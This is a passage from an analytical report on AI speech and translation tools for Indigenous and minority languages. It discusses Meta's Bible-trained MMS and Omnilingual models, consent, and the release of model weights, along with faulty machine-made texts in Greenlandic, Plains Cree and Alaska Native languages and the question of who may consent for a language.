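General chatbots were released without any Inuit partner. Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab, a non-profit in Nunavik, said that ChatGPT answers Inuktitut questions in gibberish because it uses Inuit data taken without consent (Baker, 2026, *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*). A lack of consent can't by itself explain bad Inuktitut. Likelier causes are too little good text and no speakers to check the output, and asking Inuit organisations might have helped with both.

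Heritage Lab began in 2024, after Mehdi found AI tools mistranslating Inuktitut in teaching materials. He and community members built a translator for both Nunavik dialects in two weeks with no budget. LEARN Quebec's *The Hello Kwey Podcast 2* (2025) puts its accuracy at over 70 per cent but does not explain how this was measured, so nobody can yet compare the translator with the companies' tools. Indigenous directors hold a majority on the non-profit's board and can decide what happens to the next version.

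In Iqaluit, researcher Robin Anawak is building a translation tool for learners. A developer interviewed in Eye on the Arctic's *Inuit innovators turn to AI to revitalize Inuktitut* said that others should respect a community's decision against the technology. A village can refuse a tool like Heritage Lab's, but it has no comparable way to keep its dialect out of Google Translate.

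## Meta's speech and translation models for more than 1,000 languages

Google can still correct or remove Inuktut in Google Translate because the service runs on Google's own computers. Meta builds one system to cover every language it can find data for, then lets anyone download it. In May 2023 it published the Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) models, which recognise and synthesise speech in 1,107 languages and were trained mainly on recordings of the New Testament. The speech recogniser it released in November 2025 covers more than 1,600 languages. Communities can now volunteer recordings, and Meta pays some speakers, but it has described no way for a people to keep its language out of the models.

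Meta had already taken this approach with text in 2022, when its No Language Left Behind project published the weights of NLLB-200, a translator for 200 languages. Teams working on Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu in Brazil later fine-tuned it without needing Meta's permission.

### Turning audio Bibles into speech data

Most small languages have little transcribed speech, but many have a New Testament translation that has been recorded aloud. For *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023) collected these recordings and their text from Faith Comes By Hearing, a US non-profit that distributes audio Bibles, and from the websites goto.bible and bible.com. They obtained 1,626 recordings in 1,362 languages, about 55,000 hours of speech.

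A recorded chapter can last 43 minutes, too long for a model to learn from in one piece, so the researchers had to find where each verse began and ended. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained a model on 8,000 hours of existing speech in 127 languages to estimate, moment by moment, which letter a reader was pronouncing.
2. A program compared those estimates with the known text of the chapter, found the likeliest match, and cut the audio into verses of about 12 seconds.
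3. They trained a better model on the matches that the first model was most confident about, and ran the matching again.
4. For each language, they trained a recogniser on half of the verses and used it to transcribe the other half. They discarded verses where the transcript was too far from the text.

That left 44,700 hours of speech in 1,107 languages, an average of about 40 hours each. The researchers trained one speech recogniser for all the languages and a separate synthetic voice for each.

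Almost every recording has a single reader, usually a man, so the synthetic voice for a language is modelled on one person. A full reading takes about 29 hours, based on the average chapter length, which is more than eight times the amount of speech used to build the Kanien'kéha voice in Canada. The Kanien'kéha team also started with Bible recordings, but left out readers who had died. Pratap and colleagues describe filters for background music, second speakers and mismatched text, but no check on whether readers were alive or had agreed to the use of their voices.

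Meta said it was "publicly sharing our models and code" for other researchers to build on, according to Engadget's *Meta’s open-source speech AI recognizes over 4,000 spoken languages*. The models' Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) lets anyone copy and alter them for non-commercial purposes if they credit Meta.

The researchers could not find listeners for 1,107 languages, so they tested the voices by machine. A speech recogniser transcribed each voice, and for 85 per cent of them it got no more than one character in twenty wrong. This was an easy test, because the voices read scripture and the recogniser had been trained on the same scripture readings. People also rated synthetic speech in 61 of the languages, giving it 3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for human recordings. The raters did not have to know the language, so they could judge whether a voice sounded natural but not whether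 it pronounced words correctly, which a school board would need to know before playing the voice to children.

### Christian ethicists and a count of religious words

The ethics section of the 2024 journal version discusses whether researchers may use scripture as training data and whether doing so distorts what the models produce. On the first question, the researchers consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. The researchers note that this does not hold for every religion, and give the Quran as an example.

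That addresses only how Christians feel. It leaves out the peoples whose languages these are, some of whom are not Christian and some of whom remember the missions as an attack on their culture. It also leaves out the people who read the scripture aloud, who may have been happy to record it for their neighbours without wanting their recordings used to make a synthetic voice.

To look for distortion, Pratap and colleagues compared speech recognisers trained on the scripture readings with others trained on the public FLEURS recordings, whose sentences come from Wikipedia articles. Both sets transcribed the same FLEURS recordings in 51 languages. Because the researchers had no speakers to list religious words in most of the languages, they counted a word as biased if it was at least twice as common in the scripture data as in ordinary web text. On average, the share of biased words was 0.7 percentage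 points higher in the scripture-trained models' output, which the researchers call a slight bias.

The rule was crude, picking out "you", "that" and "they" along with "jesus" in English. A Mongolian speaker found that most of the words it picked out in Mongolian were ordinary vocabulary. Two of the Persian words, those for Jesus and for spirit or ghost, were religious. The scripture-trained model wrongly produced them four times, while the other model never did. An average over many harmless words could hide a few errors of this kind.

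Transcription is also the task least likely to produce biblical phrases, because the output has to match the audio. Translation is less constrained. The IBM team found, for example, that its Guarani Mbya translator produced phrases about washing feet. None of the 51 languages is Indigenous to the Americas. The test is decent evidence that the recognisers rarely insert scripture when they transcribe languages such as Swedish or Tamil, but weak evidence for the smallest languages, where the models have little training data besides scripture.

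### Four voices in Canada

In the June 2026 statement, the First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine accuse Meta of building synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages in Canada from recordings it scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing. They say this apparently broke the publisher's terms, and that Meta released the voices without the speakers' knowledge or permission. They do not name the languages.

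The source is right as far as it can be checked. Pratap and colleagues name Faith Comes By Hearing first among their three sources, but they do not say which recordings came from each one.

The breach of terms is harder to establish, and the statement describes it as apparent. Faith Comes By Hearing's *API License Agreement* (2021) binds developers who get Bible material through its programming interface, while people who use the resulting apps have separate terms. The statement cites a third page, the publisher's general terms. Which terms applied depends on how Meta obtained the files and whether it had permission, and Pratap and colleagues explain neither. Even a proven breach would mainly wrong the publisher, which could have licensed every recording to Meta without any reader or community knowing.

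The lack of permission from speakers is the more serious charge, and the published papers give no reason to doubt it. The researchers mention no contact with the readers. Asking the readers of all 1,626 recordings would have been a big job, but it was possible, since nearly every recording had only one reader and the organisations that made them presumably kept some names. However, the statement does not quote any of the readers, so nobody outside their communities knows whether they object.

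Pine and the two organisations overstate one part of the charge. In their questions for technology companies, they write that Meta's researchers "reported" that they had consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers, and refer to Section 2.3. The journal paper has no Section 2.3. The number probably refers to an article in another journal, which the statement also links to at that point. Meta's researchers report consulting Christian ethicists and a few native speakers who checked word lists. They do not describe consulting any communities, but they do not say that they consulted none.

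Meta does not seem to have replied in public. If one of the readers complained, Meta could easily stop further downloads of his voice, because each voice is a separate model. But removing his readings from the speech recogniser would require retraining it, because all 1,107 languages share one model.

### Paid speakers for the new languages

By 2025 Meta's researchers were writing much more about consent. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) present a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had never had one. They accept that outsiders can take language data without giving anything useful back. They also argue that holding back does harm, because it leaves oral archives unsearchable and pushes young people towards languages that work on their phones.

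The main change is that Meta commissioned recordings from paid speakers in about 350 languages, aiming for an hour from each of ten native speakers per language. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers, who chose from more than 1,500 prompts, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances, and could skip any they disliked. One speaker started by imagining life as a bird and went on to describe how the local birds nest. Meta also funded African university projects and Mozilla's Common Voice, a volunteer speech collection.

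Another route is the Language Technology Partner Program, which Meta launched with UNESCO in February 2025. According to *Meta Adds Indigenous Languages to Speech and Translation AI* (Parisi, 2025), Meta sought partners who could supply more than ten hours of transcribed speech and at least 200 translated sentences. Meta announced that the resulting models would be open source. Partners therefore know the terms beforehand, an improvement on 2023, but they cannot accept the technology without also accepting the models' publication.

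The commissioned recordings and the projects that Meta funded together supplied about 12,600 hours of transcribed speech. That is between 7 and 10 per cent of the training total, a range that reflects inconsistent figures in the paper. Most of the rest came from a pool of internal, licensed and partner recordings in about 1,100 languages. The pool very probably includes the New Testament readings, because the researchers say their system builds on MMS and they test it on the same recordings. They also gave lower priority to commissioning speech in languages that MMS already covered. The paid speakers were therefore mostly people whose languages Meta did not yet have, and the communities behind the 2023 voices were the least likely to be asked to take part.

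The new arrangement also relies on individual consent. Ten people can agree to be recorded even if no language authority has discussed whether the language should be in the model. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that some people may feel financial pressure to take part, though they did not see this happen.

Meta published the commissioned recordings as well as the models. An hour of recordings from one speaker is about twice what the Canadian researchers used for their SENĆOŦEN and Gitksan voices, so a stranger now has enough material to build synthetic voices of many of the people recorded. The new models' licence, Apache 2.0, permits commercial use, which the MMS licence does not.

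### What "1,600 languages" means for the smallest ones

Keren and colleagues' best general speech recognition model gets an average of 3 per cent of characters wrong in languages with more than 50 hours of training speech, and 18 per cent in the 546 languages with less than ten hours. If errors fell at random, an 18 per cent rate would put a mistake in nearly two out of three five-letter words. Only 195 of the 546 languages had an error rate below 10 per cent.

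A recogniser trained mostly on people reading aloud may also score well on read speech but do badly when people talk freely in noisy places. For 13 languages that other collections already covered, the researchers trained one model with the newly collected recordings and one without. They tested both on clips from the same new collections, which contain spontaneous speech and everyday noise. The model trained without the new recordings got 39 per cent of characters wrong, while the model trained with them got 11.5 per cent wrong.

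Meta had a second supplier check samples in 206 of the commissioned languages, and 20 had the wrong language code. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), about half of them at Google, warn in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that developers treat languages as separate, countable things with agreed names, though speakers often see them differently. Some speakers would dispute the codes used to reach a count of 1,600 languages.

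The gap between coverage and quality is widest in translation. In March 2026, *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026) presented Meta's successor to NLLB-200 as the first translation system to support more than 1,600 languages. For many of these languages, the Bible is the only existing parallel text. The researchers note that its language is often old and formal, and that a model producing such language would sound unnatural and make errors. They accept this risk and add other material, including 1.4 million sentence pairs from the partner programme and about 2,200 sentences that they paid professionals to translate into 109 languages.

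Meta tested the system on the Gospel of John in 1,560 languages. The researchers estimated translation quality on a five-point scale, where a score of 2.5 roughly means the core meaning gets through in most sentences.

| Standard reached | NLLB-200 | Omnilingual MT (8-billion-parameter model) |
|---|---|---|
| Good translation into English (3.5 points or more) | About 130 languages | About 130 languages |
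| Passable translation into English (2.5 points or more) | 221 languages | 440 languages |
| Translation from English that is better than near-random | 300 to 400 languages | About 1,200 languages |

Doubling the number of passable languages is a real achievement, but about seven in ten of the languages tested still fall below passable. The test text also resembles the training data, since about 30 per cent of the verses in John overlap in meaning with other books of the Bible, so fewer languages would probably be passable on everyday sentences. For translation into small languages, Alastruey and colleagues say they cannot tell how many are good enough without extensive human evaluation. They have human ratings for 57 language pairs. In each of two pairs involving Indigenous languages of Mexico, Spanish into Tzotzil and Purépecha into Spanish, most of the new system's translations got the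 lowest possible score.

A separate check for toxic output flagged fewer than 1.5 per cent of translations. The definition of toxicity covers profanity and incitement to hatred, so the check would not flag a translation that added Jesus to a Guarani folk tale.

It is unclear whether Meta has published the translation models. Alastruey and colleagues write that they are "sharing the model", but in their conclusion they list only the test data as public and invite others to follow their recipes. If Meta is keeping the weights, it could still correct the system or remove a language, as Google can. The researchers do not suggest that Meta withheld the weights for that reason.

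### The case for publishing

The argument for open release is strongest for languages that no company will find profitable. Meta gave the example of Tatuyo, an Amazonian language with a few hundred speakers. Google's plan for the 1,000 most-spoken languages would not include it, and a firm that built a recogniser for Tatuyo alone could not recover the cost. A model that learns from hundreds of languages needs much less data for each, so adding Tatuyo costs little. Once people can download the model, Tatuyo speakers no longer depend on a company keeping an unprofitable service running.

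Communities can also improve a published model themselves. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest speech recogniser, which can run on low-power devices, on nine hours of Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany. The share of characters it got wrong fell from 10.4 to 2.9 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for a general model more than twenty times its size. The training took about an hour on 32 graphics processors, which a community organisation could rent. The organisation could then transcribe its elders' recordings on its own machine without sending them to anyone, which serves Indigenous data sovereignty better than most hosted services do.

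One version can transcribe languages missing from its training data. Given ten transcribed examples, it got 14 per cent of characters wrong on average in 32 such languages, compared with 26 per cent for the best model without examples. A community can use this version to add its own language when it chooses.

Outsiders can also check a model they can download. Keren and colleagues could not test Google's Universal Speech Model, a rival that Google has not published, so they had to rely on Google's own figures. Pine and the two organisations could object to the four Canadian voices partly because Meta had listed its languages and named its sources.

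### What publishing takes away

A community can adapt a published model but cannot stop anyone else from using it. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their recogniser for surveillance or unwanted moderation, and call for participatory governance and continuing dialogue. But by publishing the model, Meta had already given up the control such governance would need, since neither Meta nor a community can withdraw it from a police force that has a copy. Outsiders can also add a community's language with ten examples, so even a people that has kept its recordings from Meta could have its radio programmes transcribed.

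Poor quality also does harm. A teacher who sees her language on a list of 1,600 may reasonably assume that the translator works, and a funder may decide that the language needs no further support. Pine and the two organisations warn that exaggerated claims already draw money away from the community work that keeps people speaking their languages. Meta's researchers publish their error rates, but few teachers will find them in a paper of more than a hundred pages.

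Keren and colleagues are right that doing nothing has downsides too. That is a reason to build the tools, but on its own it isn't enough to justify Meta publishing them without asking the speakers. Smart and colleagues put the ethical responsibility towards a language's speakers ahead of the language as data. Those speakers may want a speech recogniser and still refuse to have one published.

A single model for 1,600 languages makes a people's refusal hard to respect. If the Tatuyo agree to publication and their neighbours do not, Meta can't give the Tatuyo the model without also releasing their neighbours' language, because both are in the same file. Requiring every people to agree would let one community block a tool that hundreds of others want. Meta could instead leave out the languages of peoples who refuse each time it trains a new version. Its transcribed recordings are already sorted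 by language, so for those it would mostly need to keep a list and find the right body to ask. But Meta also trained its speech encoder on 460,000 hours of untranscribed speech without identifying the languages, and it would have to sort those recordings or drop them. Others could still use the ten-example method to add a language that Meta left out, but Meta would no longer be publishing it.

Meta could also publish less, such as its speech encoder alone. The encoder is the part of the recogniser that turns sound into a form other programs can use, and it cannot transcribe or speak any language on its own. When Keren and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter encoder on the same nine hours of Upper Sorbian, it got 1.8 per cent of characters wrong, fewer than any general recogniser they tested on the language. A community with a few hours of its own transcribed recordings could therefore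 get an excellent recogniser from the encoder, and keep the finished version. The encoder would still have learned from recordings that many speakers never agreed to share, but it could not speak in a reader's voice. The 1,107 finished voices gave communities much less that they could not have made themselves, and they are the part of the release that the readers have the best reason to object to.

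## Faulty text already in circulation: Greenland, Cree and Alaska

People who download one of Meta's models know that a machine will do the translating, but readers of an encyclopaedia article, a textbook or a government notice usually get no such warning. Non-speakers filled much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine translations, and in September 2025 a Wikimedia committee agreed to close it. In late 2024 Amazon was selling Plains Cree word lists that were largely wrong, and it removed one after a broadcaster asked about it. In 2022 the US disaster agency issued notices for Alaska Native people that speakers of their languages could not understand, although nobody has shown that AI produced them. None of the publishers had a fluent speaker check the text before publishing it.

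### A Wikipedia that hardly any Greenlander wrote

Greenlandic, an official language with about 60,000 speakers, had its own Wikipedia for some two decades. According to the closing decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlanders ever contributed, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors first used experimental Greenlandic translators and later tools such as Google Translate. The results included grammatical errors, meaningless words and factual absurdities, according to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which cites a 2025 MIT report.

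Kenneth Wehr, the only active administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia edition, had academic expertise in the language and tried to rescue the edition by deleting the nonsense. Many pages looked plausible only to people who couldn't read Greenlandic. He eventually asked for the edition to be closed.

Any Wikimedia editor can make such a proposal. The Language Committee, a group of volunteers, decides on these and on proposals to open new language editions. On 12 September 2025 a member accepted Wehr's proposal, citing the risk of harm to the language, the lack of real users and a "seemingly negative attitude" to the project in Greenland.

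The word "seemingly" suggests that the committee was partly guessing what Greenlanders wanted. Greenland's official language authority, Oqaasileriffik, sets the spelling and approves new words, but the committee's explanation does not mention it. Neither publishing a page nor closing the site required its approval.

Closing the site was probably right, since one person could not keep checking everything that strangers pasted in. But the committee moved the remaining articles to the Incubator, a public Wikimedia site for trial editions, so that a future community could use them. Wikimedia also offers its editions as free downloads, so older versions of the bad pages remain in the copies people saved.

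Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (March 2026) reported the opposite development in El Salvador. Nawat has 1,135 native speakers, about a fiftieth of the Greenlandic figure. A collective of elders, other native speakers, activists and people who had learned the language spent several years running workshops on coining new words and editing the site. No group of Greenlandic speakers had taken on the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

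### How a bad page trains the next translator

Developers of language tools take much of their text from the web, and Wikipedia is a favourite source. A faulty article can therefore influence the next translator, which can then help somebody write more faulty articles:

1. A person who doesn't speak the language runs an article through a translator and publishes the output.
2. A developer's program copies the page. Another program labels it Greenlandic because its letters and word endings resemble Greenlandic, which they do even when the sentences mean nothing.
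3. Automatic filters remove duplicates and spam but leave tidy nonsense, because recognising it takes a reader. If the page has an English counterpart, software may also match the two sentence by sentence. The faulty translation then becomes parallel data, and the next model treats it as the right answer.
4. The next model learns the invented words along with the real ones.
5. Somebody uses the new translator to write more pages, and the developer of the following model collects those.

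The loop matters most for a language with little text online. Suppose a language has 2,000 web pages, of which 500 are faulty. If people use a translator trained on those pages to publish 2,000 more faulty ones, the faulty share rises from 25 to more than 60 per cent. In the English Wikipedia, with about seven million articles, 2,500 faulty pages would make up less than 0.04 per cent.

Testing may not reveal the problem either. If the developer sets aside some of the same pages for testing, a translator that repeats their mistakes will score well.

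The IBM group's work on Nheengatu is good evidence that small models learn the errors in their data. But nobody seems to have traced a specific Greenlandic mistake from a Wikipedia page into a translator and back, so the size of the effect is unknown. A developer can also break the loop at the third step by leaving out sources that a language authority considers unreliable. Wehr's deletions helped only with copies that developers made afterwards.

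### The Plains Cree word books

*The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives* was credited to Thomas Bear, supposedly a distinguished language expert who gave workshops in his community. APTN News, Canada's Indigenous broadcaster, could find no other trace of him, according to its article *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*. A search for the book's ISBN returned no results, and books for Ojibwe and Blackfoot had nearly identical covers. They cost between C$45 and C$65.

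Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor from Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation, saw within seconds that something was wrong with the sample pages. Most of the words were mistranslated or didn't exist. He also pointed out that the book's subject, adjectives, was a mistake, because Cree does not fully have them and mostly uses verbs instead.

In a working report, Arppe (2024), in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, went through the first eight verbs and seven nouns from the Plains Cree books. He found five of the verbs and three of the nouns entirely wrong. These are some of the errors that he and Lewis identified:

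| Word in the books | Meaning given | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| amisk | time | beaver |
| êkwa | thing | and |
| mîcisow | get | he or she has a meal |
| niteh | want | my heart |
| nikan | all | in the front |

The book's grammar was as bad. A Cree verb changes form to show who is acting. For "I have", the book instead put a separate word for "I" before a bare verb stem, roughly as English does, so a beginner would learn an English sentence pattern with Cree words.

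APTN ran the book's introduction through three AI detectors, and all three rated it 100 per cent AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, as APTN acknowledged, and the introduction was the easiest part to write. Arppe made a more useful comparison by asking the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree words, and got lists with the same kinds of error as the books. In one answer *nīhithaw* meant both "to sleep" and "you", and in a later one it meant "happy". Newer models may do better, but these books date from 2024 or earlier.

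The seller has not explained how the books were produced, so AI authorship remains a strong inference. The books are objectionable either way, because they contain wrong translations and were sold as teaching material under the name of an invented expert.

### Who could get the books removed

Only Amazon could take the books down. Its guidelines require authors to disclose AI-generated text but don't forbid it. Any customer could report a book as inaccurate or suspicious, and at least three reviewers had called the Cree adjectives book a scam. Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, did not know anyone at Amazon to contact. He thought linguists would have to show systematically that the books were gibberish, then pass their findings to Canada's Indigenous Languages Commissioner.

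Copyright was little help. Arppe at first feared that somebody had copied his laboratory's dictionary, but he found no sign of direct copying, and individual words, such as the Cree word for beaver, cannot be copyrighted.

Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation, a political organisation of First Nations in Ontario. She had complained about the Ojibwe books after buying one by "Noah Whitecloud" and finding it full of mistranslations, according to Academica's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property*. After an outcry on social media, the series became unavailable, then reappeared under new listings. Amazon removed the Cree adjectives book and several other titles after APTN contacted the company, but a handful of similar ones stayed on sale.

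The books cover languages well beyond Cree and Ojibwe. Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* also lists books on Inuktitut and Yurok, a language of northern California, and notes that the supposed author has a different name and community for each language. Arppe found similar titles for Kannada, which tens of millions of people speak in India, and Norn, which died out in Orkney and Shetland long ago.

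The same thing has happened with books on other subjects. A reporter for Indicator's *Amazon is selling hundreds of seemingly AI-generated biographies for children* sent Amazon a list of suspect titles, and the company had removed 198 by the time the article appeared. A seller can return by uploading again under another name, while each complaint takes someone hours of checking.

### Disaster notices that nobody could read

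After the remnants of Typhoon Merbok flooded Alaska's west coast in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired Accent on Languages, a company in Berkeley, California, to translate its notices on how to claim aid into Yugtun and Iñupiaq. About 10,000 people speak Yugtun, or Central Yup'ik, in the south-west, and about 3,000 speak Iñupiaq further north.

Julia Jimmie, a Yup'ik translator at KYUK, the public radio station in Bethel, could not understand the Yugtun notices. The linguist Gary Holton worked out why in KYUK's *Lost in translation* (2023). The supposed translation of the name of FEMA's state news desk read "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain".

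The phrases came from stories and interviews that Ekaterina Rubtsova had collected in the local speech on the Russian side of the Bering Strait in the 1940s. The Alaska Native Language Center had put a later edition on its website. Holton searched it and found "hit after hit", according to Thiessen's Associated Press report *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’* (2023). Somebody had put the phrases into the notices in what Holton called "some random order".

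One Iñupiaq brochure was written in syllabics, the script used for Inuktitut in Canada, though Iñupiaq uses Roman letters. Inuktitut speakers couldn't understand it either. FEMA spokesman Tom Kempton thought it looked like hieroglyphics when it arrived. Even so, FEMA sent translations to at least two radio stations and two newspapers, and congressional staff found the faulty Iñupiaq translation at a large Alaska Native convention in October.

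### Did AI produce the Alaska notices?

In their June 2026 statement, Pine and the two organisations write that the notices are "believed to be AI-translated". Their only source is KYUK's first report, in which nobody mentions AI, and the Associated Press did not mention it either. In High Country News' *How Alaska Natives are underserved by emergency translation services*, a lawyer complains that machine translation is often full of errors, but she is talking about translation contractors in general.

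Nobody has established that AI was involved, and the evidence suggests that it wasn't in the case of the Yugtun notices. Whole phrases in them match one book that anyone could copy from a website. Neither Google Translate nor Microsoft Translator offered Yup'ik at the time, and the faulty translations were circulating before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A model can reproduce memorised text, as the IBM group's Bible translation models did, but a much simpler explanation is that a person copied the phrases from the website.

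The syllabic brochure is harder to judge. Microsoft Translator had offered Inuktitut since January 2021, so somebody could have mistaken Inuktitut for Iñupiaq and used that service, but this is a guess, and no reporter found evidence for it. Caroline Lee, the translation company's chief executive, did not answer questions about how the errors happened.

KYUK reported in *FEMA under civil rights investigation after ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief application information* (2023) that the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office had opened an investigation because of the station's reporting. The office wanted to know whether FEMA had broken the law or its own policies, and whether it had systemic problems working with Alaska Native communities. The office does not appear to have published any findings. FEMA slides that use Typhoon Merbok as a case study blame problems with translation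 vendors' "timeliness and quality control".

A fluent reader with the power to reject the notices would have stopped them however they were produced, whereas a ban on AI would not have stopped anyone from copying folklore into a form.

After Typhoon Halong displaced more than 1,500 people in October 2025, FEMA told High Country News, for its article *Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster*, that it used only Alaska-based vendors for Alaska Native languages and required a second quality review. It did not say whether it had any rules on AI. Meanwhile, Prisma International, a Minneapolis company that advertises a mix of AI and human translation, was recruiting Yup'ik translators and describing itself as a FEMA contractor. FEMA would not say whether it planned to use Prisma in Alaska. Jimmie was willing to translate for FEMA but had questions about Prisma. Crystal Hill-Pennington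 of the University of Alaska Fairbanks raised the concern that a company could train AI on Indigenous translators' work and sell the result without involving their communities again.

### What people could demand, and what they got

| | Greenlandic Wikipedia | Plains Cree books | Alaska notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could ask for a remedy | Any Wikimedia editor | Any customer, through a report form | Residents, members of Congress and the civil rights office |
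| Who decided | Wikimedia's Language Committee | Amazon | FEMA; the contractor agreed the refund |
| Remedy | Closure | Removal of one book and several similar titles | Removal from the website, new translators, a partial refund, later a second review |
| Time taken | Years of bad pages before the 2025 decision | Removal followed APTN's enquiry; reviewers' complaints had not been enough | Complaints within about a month; refund offer about four months after the storm |
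| What stayed in circulation | Articles in the Incubator and in older downloads | Copies already sold, and similar books | Paper copies and notices already sent out |

Publicity brought results much faster than complaints did. The offices of Senator Lisa Murkowski and Representative Mary Peltola, who is Yup'ik, told FEMA about the errors, and the agency took the notices off its website. According to VICE News, Peltola's office confirmed that FEMA had also begun working with the Language Interpreter Center at the Alaska Institute for Justice. The company later offered a refund, five days after KYUK's first report (KYUK, *Company to refund FEMA for botched Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translations*, 2023).

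Early reports put the price of the work at $27,800, but Lee said that FEMA had paid $5,116.41, for translations into several languages, before the contract expired. She said the company returned to FEMA the $3,385.13 billed for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. FEMA said in January 2023 that it no longer worked with the company. By October, a federal database listed nearly $480,000 in other FEMA contracts opened with the company since September 2022, though it was unclear how much FEMA had paid out.

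FEMA also said that the errors had not led to anyone being denied aid. That may be true of people who applied, but it doesn't cover residents who read a useless notice and never applied. The agency had approved about 1,300 people by mid-January 2023, in a region where the storm may have affected 21,000. Many residents could manage in English, which limits the likely harm, but nobody seems to have counted those who gave up on applying.

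The Alaska remedy went furthest because a government agency owed these residents a service, and they had representatives who could put pressure on it. KYUK (2025) credits the scandal and the investigation with changes to FEMA's policies. Cree learners could turn only to a seller they couldn't identify and a shop that could decide as it liked. Wikimedia's process was more open, and its committee gave reasons. But none of the three routes gave a language authority more say than any other complainant.

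### Why errors weigh more where few readers are fluent

If 100 people read a page with a serious mistake in it and one reader in a hundred is fluent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 can spot it. If one in a thousand is fluent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent (1 − 0.999^100).

How soon faulty text is caught depends on how many fluent people read it, which can differ greatly from how many speak the language. Greenlandic has about six times as many speakers as Yup'ik, yet its bad articles lasted for years because hardly any Greenlanders used the site. The Alaska notices went to places where speakers would see them, including a radio station with its own Yup'ik translator.

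Beginners are the readers least able to spot errors in a language book. Someone learning French from a bad book will soon meet the right word in a film, another book or a better dictionary, but someone learning Plains Cree alone in a city may have little else to compare it with and may discover a mistake only when an elder doesn't understand. Anishinabek News quoted a warning that new learners would become "hurt and discouraged" when they tried to use what they had learned.

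Correcting errors also takes time from the few people who can teach. Arppe had to go through the Cree entries word by word to rebut books that somebody may have produced with a handful of prompts. Lewis's answer was to teach more people, including those in towns and cities far from Cree communities, and to do more of the teaching online.

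## Who may speak for a language: interviews and the Lakota dispute

A rule that developers must obtain consent works only if somebody is entitled to give it. On the Rio Negro an Indigenous assembly could give consent, and in Nunavut an elected government did. Most languages have no such body, or have several that disagree. Speakers of Indigenous languages from Mexico to the Andes, interviewed by researchers, disagreed about who should own language data and whether anyone should publish an unfinished translator. In North and South Dakota, the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe has sued an outside organisation over recordings of tribal elders, and the organisation replies that the elders were free to make their own agreements.

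### What 22 speakers wanted from a translator

Mager and colleagues asked 22 speakers, who were language activists, teachers and community leaders, what they thought of machine translation. They found them through project websites, personal contacts and a call on social media. The participants belonged to 12 peoples, including the Nahua, Zapotec, Otomí, Quechua and Aymara. They answered 12 questions anonymously, and all but one participant answered in Spanish. A Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist also gave longer interviews.

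| Question | What participants answered |
|---|---|
| Does your community restrict sharing its language with outsiders? | 17 of 22 said no |
| Which subjects suit machine translation? | Everyday talk (15 participants); science and education, culture and traditions, medicine and health (14 each) |
| Who should own the data? | The community (29 per cent of answers), the speakers who took part (21 per cent), the outside research team (17 per cent) |
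| Should researchers publish an experimental translator? | About 12 in favour and 10 against |

Most participants wanted a translator. They mentioned using it in hospitals, government offices and teaching, and some hoped it would raise the standing of their language. When the researchers asked which subjects a machine should not translate, most could not think of any. Those who could usually named religion, including ceremonies and sacred songs "like those of a healer". Some feared that a translator would reveal ceremonial secrets, and others worried about the influence of Western religion. A few were concerned about their community's internal affairs, since an assembly that deliberates in its own language can keep its plans from outsiders. One participant would also have excluded medicine and science, which most of the others welcomed.

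A developer can respect such a list only in part. If the developer leaves sacred songs out of the training data, the model cannot repeat them, but it will still try to translate any song that a user pastes in. An operator could block such requests only on a hosted service.

The participants thought it important for research teams to include community members, but only one wrote that researchers needed official permission. Many wanted the data to be public, one of them "always with the endorsement and consent of the community". Another was wary of universities because academics and libraries held recordings that the participant's own people could not access. Someone else expected outside experts to standardise a language that has many variants, and called this "a tremendous mistake".

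People disagreed about experimental translators partly because they expected different things to happen after release. Opponents feared that learners would pick up the mistakes. Most supporters expected a poor system to improve as people corrected it, and one called that prospect "excellent". That expectation is more reasonable for a hosted service than for published weights.

One participant rejected a veto, writing that "no one has the right to restrict the spread of the language". Mager and colleagues could not have got that answer from a council, which is a good reason to ask individuals as well. But their 22 volunteers were people researchers could reach online, and most already taught or campaigned for their languages. People who avoid outsiders, or who speak neither Spanish nor English, were much less likely to take part. The researchers stress that the participants spoke for themselves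 and not for their peoples.

Mager and colleagues therefore advise developers to agree on ownership with each community before work starts, and to make special financial agreements for commercial uses. They accept that some places have no central authority to ask. Artdaily's *Conference explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages* (2026) reports on a lecture in Mexico City on 2 September 2026 in which Mager again asked who creates the data, who preserves them and who may use them. He recommended collaboration with communities from design to use, but this does not settle who decides when the collaborators disagree.

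### What 17 researchers in Australia advised

For *It's how you do things that matters* (2024), Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson interviewed 17 researchers who build speech and language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. They held the hour-long interviews between October 2022 and June 2023, when all three worked at Google Research. They started with researchers whose published work they knew and asked them to recommend others.

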